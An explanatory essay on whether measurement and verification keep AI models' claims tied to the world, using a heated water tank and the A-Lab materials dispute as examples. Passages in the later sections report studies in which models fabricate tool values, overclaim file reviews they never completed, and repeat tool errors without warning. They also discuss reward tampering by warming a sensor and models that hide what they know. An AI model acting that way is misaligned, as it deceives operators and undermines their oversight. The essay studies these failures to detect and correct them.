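If the water heats at 5 °C a minute and the delay is one minute, the water never goes above 85 °C. This holds for every starting temperature below 80 °C and every pattern of hot water use, and no number of tests could cover all of those cases.

The proof also shows what engineers have to measure. The water is safe if rL is below 10, so they need good upper limits on the heating rate and the delay. If limescale on the sensor later increases the delay to three minutes, the water can reach 95 °C. The proof would still be valid, but one of its assumptions would be false.

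### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed using this approach for AI systems in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the outside world.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

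In the tank example, the world model consists of the limits on the heating rate and the delay, and the specification is that the water stays below 90 °C. In 2024 the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched Safeguarded AI, a programme based on similar ideas, which Dalrymple directed.

Critics doubt that anyone can build the world models. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that the most serious threats from AI involve systems, such as human bodies and societies, that are too complex to model and measure in enough detail for a proof. Leveson's column makes a similar point about engineering, that complete mathematical models of complex physical systems don't exist.

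Supporters can reply that a proof doesn't need a complete model. The tank proof leaves out how water circulates and what the tank is made of. It needs only a limit on the rate and a limit on the delay, and it covers every combination within those limits. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise ask for a guarantee relative to a world model, which can allow for a range of possibilities.

But a wider range makes it harder to prove anything useful. If the delay could be as long as ten minutes, the engineers could guarantee safety only with a heater that warmed the water by less than 1 °C a minute. A model that allowed for everything people might do with a system's advice would probably rule out nearly all useful advice. The proposal looks most promising for machines with a few measurable limits, such as controllers and chips, and least promising where the outcome depends on many people. Even for machines,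 someone has to measure the limits, just as someone has to measure a simulator's errors before using the simulation lemma to guarantee anything about a robot.

### Three hundred tests without a failure

Tests can supply the measurements that a proof needs, and they can also estimate directly how often a system fails. Suppose each trial has the same probability p of failure and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in n trials is then:

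P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

A system that fails in 1 per cent of trials has a probability of about 0.049 of passing 300 in a row, and a system that fails more often has a lower one. Passing all 300 trials therefore puts the failure rate below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after trials with no failures is 3 divided by the number of trials. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent, and engineers would need 473 trials with only one failure to bring it down to 1 per cent.

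The trials are often less independent than they look. Suppose the engineers run 30 trials a day for ten days, and a fault such as a loose connection either lasts the whole day or doesn't occur that day. For that fault, the 300 trials amount to only ten independent tests, and ten days without a failure show only that the fault affects fewer than about 26 per cent of days.

The limit also applies to the failure rate averaged over the conditions in the sample. Suppose steam surrounds the sensor for one hour in every 2,000, and the system always fails when it does. A random sample of 300 hours has about a 14 per cent chance of including an hour with steam. The true failure rate is 0.05 per cent, so it would be correct to conclude that the rate is below 1 per cent. But an operator who can see steam coming from the tank could not rely on that conclusion, because the system always fails when steam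 surrounds the sensor.

Tests of software are harder to generalise from than tests of many physical things. Paulson compares testing software to test-driving a car that runs beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. A driver can usually guess how an ordinary car will handle a slightly steeper hill, because small changes in the road tend to have small effects. The network that learned taxi routes was less predictable, because a few unexpected turns could make it fail on a route it normally got right.

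### Armstrong's predictive test

In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, Stuart Armstrong proposes a test of grounding that is relative to a stated set of environments. A variable inside a system is a symbol for a variable outside it if knowing the inner one lets you predict the outer one well in those environments. You can measure this by mutual information, which is how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about the other on average.

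Suppose the water in the tank is equally likely to be above or below 80 °C. Finding out which would give the operator one bit of information. A model has an internal indicator that is right with probability q, whether the water is above or below. The indicator then carries:

information = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

If the indicator is right 95 per cent of the time, it carries about 0.71 bits of information. If steam heats the sensor so that the indicator always shows "above", it carries no information, although it is right half the time because the water is above 80 °C half the time.

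| Conditions | How often the indicator is right | Information about the water |
|---|---|---|
| No steam | 95% | 0.71 bits |
| Steam a tenth of the time | 90.5% | 0.56 bits |
| Steam all the time | 50% | 0 bits |

By Armstrong's test, the indicator is a good symbol for the water's temperature when there is no steam, but not a symbol for it when there is constant steam. He thinks people often argue about whether a machine "really" represents something because they have different environments in mind. For instance, a thermostat's internal state ordinarily follows the room's temperature. If someone leaves its thermometer in the sun or replaces the wire, the state still follows the current in the wire but no longer follows the room's temperature. A person who wanted the right answer would move the thermometer into the shade, but a clever enough opponent could fool the person too.

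As in the guessing game, two possible meanings of a symbol may always occur together. If every cat in a set of pictures is black and every dog is white, a network's output that predicts "cat" predicts "black" equally well. Armstrong says that asking which one the output stands for has no real meaning in that environment.

Armstrong called this a solution to the symbol grounding problem, but it leaves out part of what Harnad wanted explained. Tree rings pass the test for a tree's age. An indicator that was always wrong would also pass, because anyone who knew to reverse it would get a full bit of information from it. The information is useful only to someone who knows how to read the indicator, and Harnad asked how symbols could have meaning without such a reader. A commenter on Armstrong's post similarly objected that starting with variables assumes the gap has already been bridged.

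The definition also makes some errors hard to describe. In constant steam, the indicator stops being a symbol for the water's temperature, so on this definition it isn't wrong about the water. Under teleosemantics, the indicator could still count as wrong because of its history. Armstrong's version is more practical for checking a model, because engineers can measure how well one variable predicts another and must state the conditions in which they measured it.

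### An audit in six parts

In *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) propose checking a system's predictions, as well as where its mechanisms came from, whether it uses them, and how it handles new combinations of familiar words. Before the audit, the auditor must state what each symbol is supposed to mean, how to measure errors, and which conditions to test.

They tried this on a small network that receives commands such as "RED NORTH" and outputs a point on a simulated plane. "RED" stands for a landmark at (8, 8), "BLUE" for one at (2, 2), and each direction for a step of one unit, so the correct response to "RED WEST" is (7, 8). The network learned by trial and error over 20,000 attempts, which never included "RED WEST" or "BLUE EAST". An output counted as a success if it was within 0.5 units of the target.

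| Part of the audit | What the auditor checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Whether the mechanisms belong to the system, and whether it learned them | All belonged to the network, which learned them in training |
| Single symbols | How far each word's output is from its intended meaning | At most 0.098 units |
| Combinations | The same for whole commands | Seven of eight succeeded; "RED WEST" was 0.580 units off |
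| Causal contribution | Whether success depends on a chosen mechanism, and whether training kept the mechanism for that reason | Disabling it left no successes; the reason training kept it is unknown |
| Robustness | How far the output moves when something disturbs the network's internal state | Up to 0.840 units for a disturbance of size 0.5 |
| Composition | Whether commands match the sum of their words, and whether new commands succeed | Within 0.062 units for trained commands; one of two new commands succeeded |

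The check on origin keeps auditors from crediting the system with their own work. If an auditor fits a probe to translate the network's states into positions, the probe counts as a measuring instrument, not part of the network. In the gridworld, the network produced the positions itself.

The checks on symbols and combinations are most informative together. Given "RED" alone, the network output about (8.03, 7.96), and given "WEST" alone, about (−1.08, −0.06). Adding these gives a point only 0.115 units from the correct answer to "RED WEST". But given both words together, the network output (7.52, 8.26), which missed the target. An auditor who tested only single words and familiar commands would have found nothing wrong.

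A second version of the network, which learned from the correct positions, succeeded at both new commands. But its outputs for them were 0.458 and 0.334 units from the sums of its outputs for the separate words, compared with at most 0.057 for trained commands. So it passed without combining the words in the expected way, which a count of successes would not have shown.

To test whether the mechanism that adds later words to the first one contributed to the network's success, Quigley and Maynard disabled it. The network then gave the same output for "RED NORTH" as for "RED", and all seven commands that had succeeded failed. This shows that the network's success depended on the mechanism at the time of the test.

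The robustness result shows that random testing can miss the worst case. In 256 random disturbances of the internal state, the output moved by 0.095 units on average. The worst possible disturbance of the same size would move it by 0.840 units, nearly nine times as far. Quigley and Maynard could calculate the worst case exactly because the network's last step is a simple linear formula. Like a proof, their calculation covers every possible internal state, but it concerns only what happens inside the network.

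The audit doesn't show why training kept the mechanism. The reward depended on getting close to the target, with a bonus for getting within 0.5 units, so training may have kept the mechanism because it improved closeness in general, not because it produced successes. Retraining with a reward that ignored direction would help test whether the direction words mattered, and separating the effect of closeness from that of the bonus would need another comparison. Quigley and Maynard did neither. They add that gradient training adjusts one network rather than choosing among competing variants, so calling it selection needs an argument. Not knowing why training kept the mechanism is a problem for applying Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, in which a state has content partly because of why training kept it.

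Quigley and Maynard also reach no overall verdict, because they set a pass mark only for the size of the causal effect. The pass mark can make a large difference to the result. If success meant getting within 0.6 units, all eight commands would have succeeded. They say auditors should choose pass marks before seeing the results and justify them by the consequences of error.

### Does passing the audit show meaning?

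A system that passes the audit's accuracy checks agrees with the auditor's standard, but Quigley and Maynard accept that this agreement may not be the same as meaning. Their example is a program whose designer has hard-coded what every expression stands for in some mathematical structure. If the auditor's standard uses the same assignments, the program scores perfectly on accuracy and composition, but that doesn't show that the word "cat" is connected to any cats.

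The score can also depend on which reasonable standard the auditor picks. Quigley and Maynard audited an older set of word vectors against people's ratings of word pairs. They found that 78 per cent of the words were within the allowed error when people rated how related the two words were, but only 55 per cent were when people rated how similar their meanings were.

Putnam's shuffle also applies to the gridworld. Suppose a second auditor rotates the plane 180 degrees, so that "RED" stands for (2, 2), "BLUE" for (8, 8) and "WEST" for a step to the east, and reads the network's outputs the same way. Every error stays the same size, so the accuracy scores can't show which auditor is right. The plane exists only as numbers in a computer, and those numbers don't determine which direction is west.

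If the network controlled a robot on a factory floor, the second auditor's reading would fail. The robot would roll towards one landmark and away from the other, and anyone with a tape measure could check where it stopped. The reading would then be judged against a physical position, which doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the network's numbers.

Whether that would be enough for meaning depends on the theory. For Harnad, being able to find the right object is a large part of grounding, so the result would be direct evidence of it, though only for the few words tested. Teleosemanticists would also need the missing evidence about training, and Searle would say the robot still understood nothing. An engineer who wants to know whether the robot will stop at the right tank doesn't have to choose between these theories, but she does need to test the robot on that floor, including on commands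 it has never received.

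## Can measurement and experiment keep a model's claims tied to the world?

Measurement can keep a model's claims tied to the world only while new readings can still change the model's outputs, and only for conditions that the instruments measure. An audit shows how a system performed on the day of the test, but the operator of a heating plant, for example, also needs to detect errors on later days.

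Reynolds argues that no theory of content ensures that a model's claims stay tied to the world. Even if a trained model's states are about water temperatures, the failure of a tank's heater tonight won't change the model's output tomorrow unless something connects the tank to the model.

### Old corrections and new ones

A text-trained model benefits from corrections people made in the past. Engineers measured tanks, found mistakes in their manuals and revised them, and a model trained on the manuals picks up those corrections. Reynolds calls this inherited constraint and contrasts it with live constraint, in which something that goes wrong now can affect what the system produces now. Inherited constraint works well for the boiling point of water in La Paz, which hasn't changed since people measured it.

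Training a model on human text doesn't guarantee that the world constrains its claims, even indirectly through the people who wrote the text. Propagandists, for example, revise their work to suit an audience or a party. A model trained on propaganda inherits the effects of those revisions, which may have nothing to do with whether the claims are true.

Reynolds makes a similar distinction about training with automatic checks. During training, a proof checker or a set of unit tests detects errors, and the training loop changes the model in response. After training, the model keeps the benefit but the loop no longer runs, so a model that learned arithmetic this way still can't check whether today's figure for the tank is right. When a user points out a mistake, the correction may also last only for the rest of that conversation, unless the system saves it and loads it into the next one.

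### What a live correction needs

Reynolds lists five features that a system needs for corrective control. Suppose the tank's main sensor has drifted:

- *Target access*: the water's temperature affects something that the system receives.
- *Detectability*: the system can register a mismatch between its claim and some standard.
- *Independence*: the second thermometer doesn't share the first one's fault.
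- *Attribution*: the mismatch is specific enough to guide a response, for instance by pointing to the sensor and not the heater.
- *Effective uptake*: someone or something can act on the mismatch in time, and the action makes the output more accurate.

All five features have to lie on one connected path. In Reynolds's example, a separate monitor issues a correct alert that a thermometer has drifted, but everyone ignores it. The first four features are present, but nothing gets corrected. Reynolds counts the people as part of the arrangement, so he treats this as a missing capacity rather than bad luck.

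It is easy to overestimate how independent a checker is of the model it checks. Suppose a model makes 1,000 statements, 100 of them wrong, and two checkers are each right 90 per cent of the time. If the first checker errs on exactly the statements the model got wrong, it catches none of them. If the second checker's errors are unrelated to the model's, it catches about 90 of the 100 but also flags about 90 correct statements. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish the two checkers, so Reynolds proposes measuring how often a checker repeats the model's error when the model is wrong, and how often it flags correct outputs.

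### Which additions should help with which tasks?

If the missing route explains a model's errors, adding a route should help only with tasks that need it. Reynolds's predictions include these:

| Addition | Where it should help | Where errors should remain |
|---|---|---|
| Preference feedback | Conversation, and facts that raters can check | Facts that raters can't check |
| Retrieval of records | Recent or well-documented facts | Questions that need a new measurement or experiment |
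| Calculators and code execution | Calculations, and code that the system can run and revise | Wrong choice of tool, old data, tests that miss the real aim |
| Images and other sensor input | Recognising objects and scenes | Calibrated measurement and the effects of actions |
| Results of actions, or expert review | Tasks where failures show up quickly and have a clear cause | Tasks where feedback is rare or indirect |

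He proposes a test with two kinds of medical question, those that guidelines answer and those that require a current measurement of the patient. Retrieval should mainly help with the first kind, and a measuring tool with the second. If retrieval helped equally with both, that would count against his scheme.

Reynolds admits that a simpler theory, that systems do better when they have relevant information, predicts the same result. So his scheme would have to predict new combinations of tools and tasks better than the simpler theory does, without anyone adjusting it afterwards. He has tried the statistical analysis on simulated data but has only proposed the tests on real systems.

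Other studies are relevant to individual predictions. The research on raters and sycophancy fits what he says about preference feedback, and he cites a 2021 study in which retrieval reduced invented facts in conversation. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) tested 18 models on 1,272 photographs of instruments such as pressure gauges and rulers. The best model gave the correct unit 96.2 per cent of the time but the correct value only 30.7 per cent.

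This looks like the pattern Reynolds predicts, but it is weak support because the study didn't compare the same models with and without images. The models also failed largely because they misjudged where a pointer or a mark was, a failure of the perception that images are supposed to help with. Better training may fix this, but even a perfect reading of a gauge in a photograph wouldn't show whether the gauge was accurate.

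### How a thermometer earns trust

A gauge is trustworthy when people have compared it with a more accurate standard. NIST, the American standards institute, calls a measurement *traceable* if records show a complete chain of calibrations linking it to a reference standard, along with the uncertainty that each calibration adds.

A NIST guide describes a chain of thermometer calibrations. An instrument company sends its reference thermometer to NIST, which returns it with a report on the results and their uncertainty. The company uses the reference to maintain a working standard, which it uses to calibrate its customers' thermometers. After a suitable interval, each customer sends the thermometer back for recalibration.

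The uncertainties accumulate along the way. Suppose the typical error is 0.01 °C at the national laboratory, 0.05 °C for the company's reference, 0.1 °C for its working standard and 0.2 °C for the calibration of the plant's thermometer, with another 0.3 °C for drift since then. If these errors are independent, they combine as follows:

√(0.01² + 0.05² + 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.38 °C

Doubling this gives a range that should include the true temperature about 95 per cent of the time, so a reading of 62.0 °C means 62.0 °C give or take about 0.8 °C. More frequent recalibration would reduce this margin, but a better national standard would hardly change it.

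The same arithmetic shows that two thermometers of this quality in the same water should usually agree to within about 1.1 °C if their errors are independent. A difference of 2 °C therefore suggests a fault, while 0.5 °C doesn't. But if the company calibrated both against the same faulty working standard, they can agree and both be wrong. Checking them against melting ice avoids this problem because the ice isn't part of the company's calibration chain.

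NIST's *GMP 13* (2019) warns that a NIST test number is no evidence that another organisation's measurement is traceable. A language model can also write "traceable to NIST" when nobody has calibrated anything.

*A.2 Establishing Metrological Traceability* requires specifying the quantity to be measured before building the traceability chain. "The temperature of the water in the tank" could mean the temperature at the top, at the bottom or on average.

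### From the water to the sentence

Calibration normally ends at the instrument's display. When a model reports the reading, there are several more steps at which an error can enter:

| Step | What can go wrong | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Placing the sensor | It is at the top, and the water at the bottom is cooler | A thermometer at other depths |
| Sensing | The sensor has drifted, or limescale delays it | A reference thermometer, while the temperature changes |
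| Sending the reading | It is an hour old, in Fahrenheit, or from another tank | Timestamps and units; heating one tank to see which reading changes |
| Delivering it to the model | The value is missing or corrupted | An error signal that software checks |
| Interpreting it | The model misreads a photograph of a dial | A digital sensor, or a person looking at the same dial |
| Writing the sentence | The model outputs a different number | Software that compares the sentence with the logged reading |

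Engineers have long dealt with the first three steps. The last three depend on how the model handles its input, and recent experiments have found errors at each.

Reading a dial is harder for models when the needle moves. In *Lost in Motion*, Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues (2026) tested two GPT-5 models and two Gemini 3 models on 54 videos of gauges. A model passed if its average error was within 5 per cent of the gauge's range and its readings rose and fell closely with the true ones. Only GPT-5.4 Thinking passed, and only on one type of gauge. Other readings often changed in sudden steps or stayed flat while the needle moved. All four models read a digital clock in the same videos almost perfectly, so a digital sensor would probably have avoided most of these errors.

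Newer systems may do better. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google's robotics model led in the company's own tests on ten types of instrument, including liquid thermometers. Fu and colleagues argue that a model used to read instruments becomes part of the measuring system, so it needs a stated uncertainty like any other part. For the plant, an engineer could include the model's typical misreading in the calculation above. If the misreading were 2 °C, the total uncertainty would be about 2.04 °C, and the thermometer's careful calibration would make almost no difference.

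A model may also report a reading when the sensor has returned none. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had models request values from simulated tools, including sensors, that never returned a usable result. When the tool reported an error, the main model never misrepresented the result. When the tool reported success but returned the word "redacted" instead of a value, the model made up a value, repeated the useless one as an answer or gave a false reason for declining in 45.3 per cent of cases. Across all the failure types the rate was 14.1 per cent. Adding one sentence to the instructions, requiring the model to state before answering whether retrieval had worked, cut this to 0.87 per cent.

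The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is fairly old, though Sethi and colleagues found the same problem in three others. The remedy takes little effort and is worth using, but it works best when the tool's output shows the failure. It is less useful for a fault such as a sensor stuck at 80 °C, because the reading looks normal.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested how 14 models handled plausible errors by altering their tools' results. The models repeated a plausible wrong answer from search results 68 per cent of the time on average, and a wrong number from a code tool, similar in size to the correct one, 35.5 per cent of the time. They often did this even on questions they had answered correctly without the tool. Some models' written reasoning contained the right value or expressed doubt about the result, but their final answers still gave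 the wrong value without a warning.

A model in a heating plant should usually repeat the sensor's value, since it has no better source. The result is more worrying for a plant with two thermometers, because the operator can't count on the model to mention when they disagree. Ordinary software should compare the two readings and raise an alarm if they differ.

The last error in the chain occurs when a model has the correct reading but reports something else. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), models answered 158 multiple-choice questions using a program that simulates the chemistry of water. Some received the program's whole report, and others received a table of contents and chose which lines to read. Both groups computed the correct value about equally often, but the group that chose lines gave it as their answer less often. Software can fix this by comparing the number in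 the model's sentence with the number in the log, or by copying the reading into the sentence directly. A better sensor wouldn't help, because the reading is already correct.

A model's reports of its own checks also need to be verified. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents sets of files to review, and in 67.9 per cent of runs they left at least one required file completely unread. Most reports on those runs either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files. So if a model outputs "I compared both thermometers", the plant's log should show that it requested both readings.

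### The reading or the water?

A faulty sensor causes a deeper problem if developers train the model on its readings, because the model may learn to predict the readings instead of the condition they stand for. This is one reason we can't always trust a model's outputs to reveal what it knows. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains this as the problem of finding out what a model knows when its outputs can't be trusted to reveal it.

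Suppose developers train a network to state a water tank's temperature from records of fuel use, weather and maintenance, and score its answers against a sensor. The sensor is accurate on 990 of 1,000 days and reads high on the other ten, always just after a certain kind of repair. A network that states the water's actual temperature matches the sensor on 990 days, while one that also learns the effect of the repairs and states what the sensor will read matches it on all 1,000, so training favours the second network. That network may well have an internal state that tracks the water's temperature, because this helps it predict the sensor, but training never rewarded it for reporting that state when the sensor was wrong.

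The problem is worse if the system can act. A controller rewarded whenever the sensor reads 80 °C could earn its reward by warming the sensor, much as the simulated robot hand earned approval by blocking the camera's view.

The main reply is to take more measurements. If the water really warms up, the gas meter turns, the outlet pipe gets hotter and the water expands. Warming only the sensor produces none of these changes. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) argues that real successes and faked ones should therefore differ in structure, which may make tampering easier to detect than other information a model might have but leave out of its output. A single video can contain enough detail to show that something is wrong, so the measurements needn't come from several instruments.

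Measurements kept out of training are especially useful because the network can't have been trained to match them directly. An engineer could keep one thermometer out of the training data, then warm the main sensor while the water stays cool. If the model's statement matches the sensor, the model was predicting readings. A statement that matches the water's actual temperature is good evidence that the model tracks the water, at least for this kind of fault.

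But once an instrument's readings are in the training data, the network can learn to predict that instrument's faults too. A network that predicted every instrument perfectly would get a perfect score even if it never reported the water's temperature. An instrument held back from training also tests only what it measures, under the faults that somebody thought to create. The 2023 benchmarks paper describes its own optimism as speculative and expresses uncertainty about whether anyone can reliably detect tampering in every case.

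This limit hardly matters for the temperature of a tank of water, because thermometers are cheap and there are many ways to check them. It matters more for conditions that are hard to measure, such as how the atoms in a powder are arranged.

### The A-Lab's new materials

In November 2023, researchers at Berkeley and Google DeepMind reported that an automated laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted over 17 days (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*). Software chose a recipe for each compound by analogy with published ones. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace, ground up the result and put it in an X-ray machine.

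A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Two machine-learning models used the pattern to estimate which compounds the powder contained and how much of each. Automated Rietveld refinement then checked these estimates by adjusting a description of the crystal until the calculated pattern fit the measured one. If the target compound made up less than half of the powder, another algorithm used the reactions seen so far to choose a new recipe.

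Only about 30 per cent of the 353 recipes produced their targets, which shows that published precedent was an unreliable guide. The second algorithm learned from physical results and found better recipes for nine targets, including six that the first recipes hadn't produced. A model with only the literature could have proposed the same first recipes, but it would have had no way to find out that they failed.

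The dispute was about what the X-ray patterns showed. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the reported compounds and concluded that none of them was new. They judged that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials with disordered atoms, meaning that two metals share the same positions at random instead of occupying separate positions in a repeating pattern. If the two metals have similar numbers of electrons, it may be impossible to distinguish ordered from disordered crystals with X-rays.

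Leeman and colleagues also objected to looking only for evidence that the target was present. Before claiming a new material, a chemist should check whether known materials, including leftover ingredients, could explain the pattern. Different structures can produce the same pattern, so even an excellent fit doesn't prove the structure is right.

In their 2026 *Author Correction*, the A-Lab's researchers said that "new" had meant new to the platform, not necessarily new to science. Their manual re-analysis of the X-ray diffraction patterns, which outside reviewers assessed, confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive from diffraction alone. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The amended count is 36 out of 57.

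In the correction, the A-Lab team largely concedes the point about novelty. The two sides disagree more about identification, where Leeman and colleagues thought the A-Lab had wrongly characterised the vast majority of its products. They disagree partly because they define success differently. In the amended paper, the team counts a partly disordered version of the target as a success, while the critics count it as a known material if somebody had already made it. The re-analysis used the same X-ray patterns, so it could correct the software's interpretation of them but could not supply information they lacked.

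In Reynolds's terms, the A-Lab was weakest on independence. Its targets came from a database that describes every compound as ordered, and the expected patterns for those targets were calculated from the same database. An error about disorder could therefore affect both the prediction and the check. The loop that improved recipes also depended on the check, so if the software misidentified a known material as the target, the algorithm would count the recipe as a success and stop searching.

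*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that future automated laboratories add independent measurements of a different kind and count attempted, reported and confirmed compounds separately. Neutron diffraction, for example, can often distinguish metals that look alike in X-ray diffraction, because neutrons scatter from the nuclei. Chemical analysis can show which elements are present, but, as Leeman and colleagues point out, it gives only an average composition if the powder is a mixture.

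Later work has mostly improved the analysis of the X-ray patterns. *Dara* (2025) presents software that produces several possible explanations of a pattern instead of only one, which addresses part of the critics' complaint. *The Precursor Genome* (2026) used it on 1,351 scans of 1,035 samples that the A-Lab had made from pairs of ingredients. For a small fraction of the candidate materials, the software still could not make a reliable identification, partly because the reference databases are incomplete.

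Human experts also still review the results. In *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), the A-Lab carried out the reactions and Dara made the first identifications, which human experts then evaluated. *AutoXRD* (2026), which uses language models to analyse X-ray patterns, is also meant to support expert review, not replace it. One reason for caution is that the usual score for a Rietveld fit can be good for a wrong structure or poor for a correct one, as *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* (2026) notes. An expert can catch a wrong structure that scores well, but if two structures produce the same pattern, the expert also needs another measurement.
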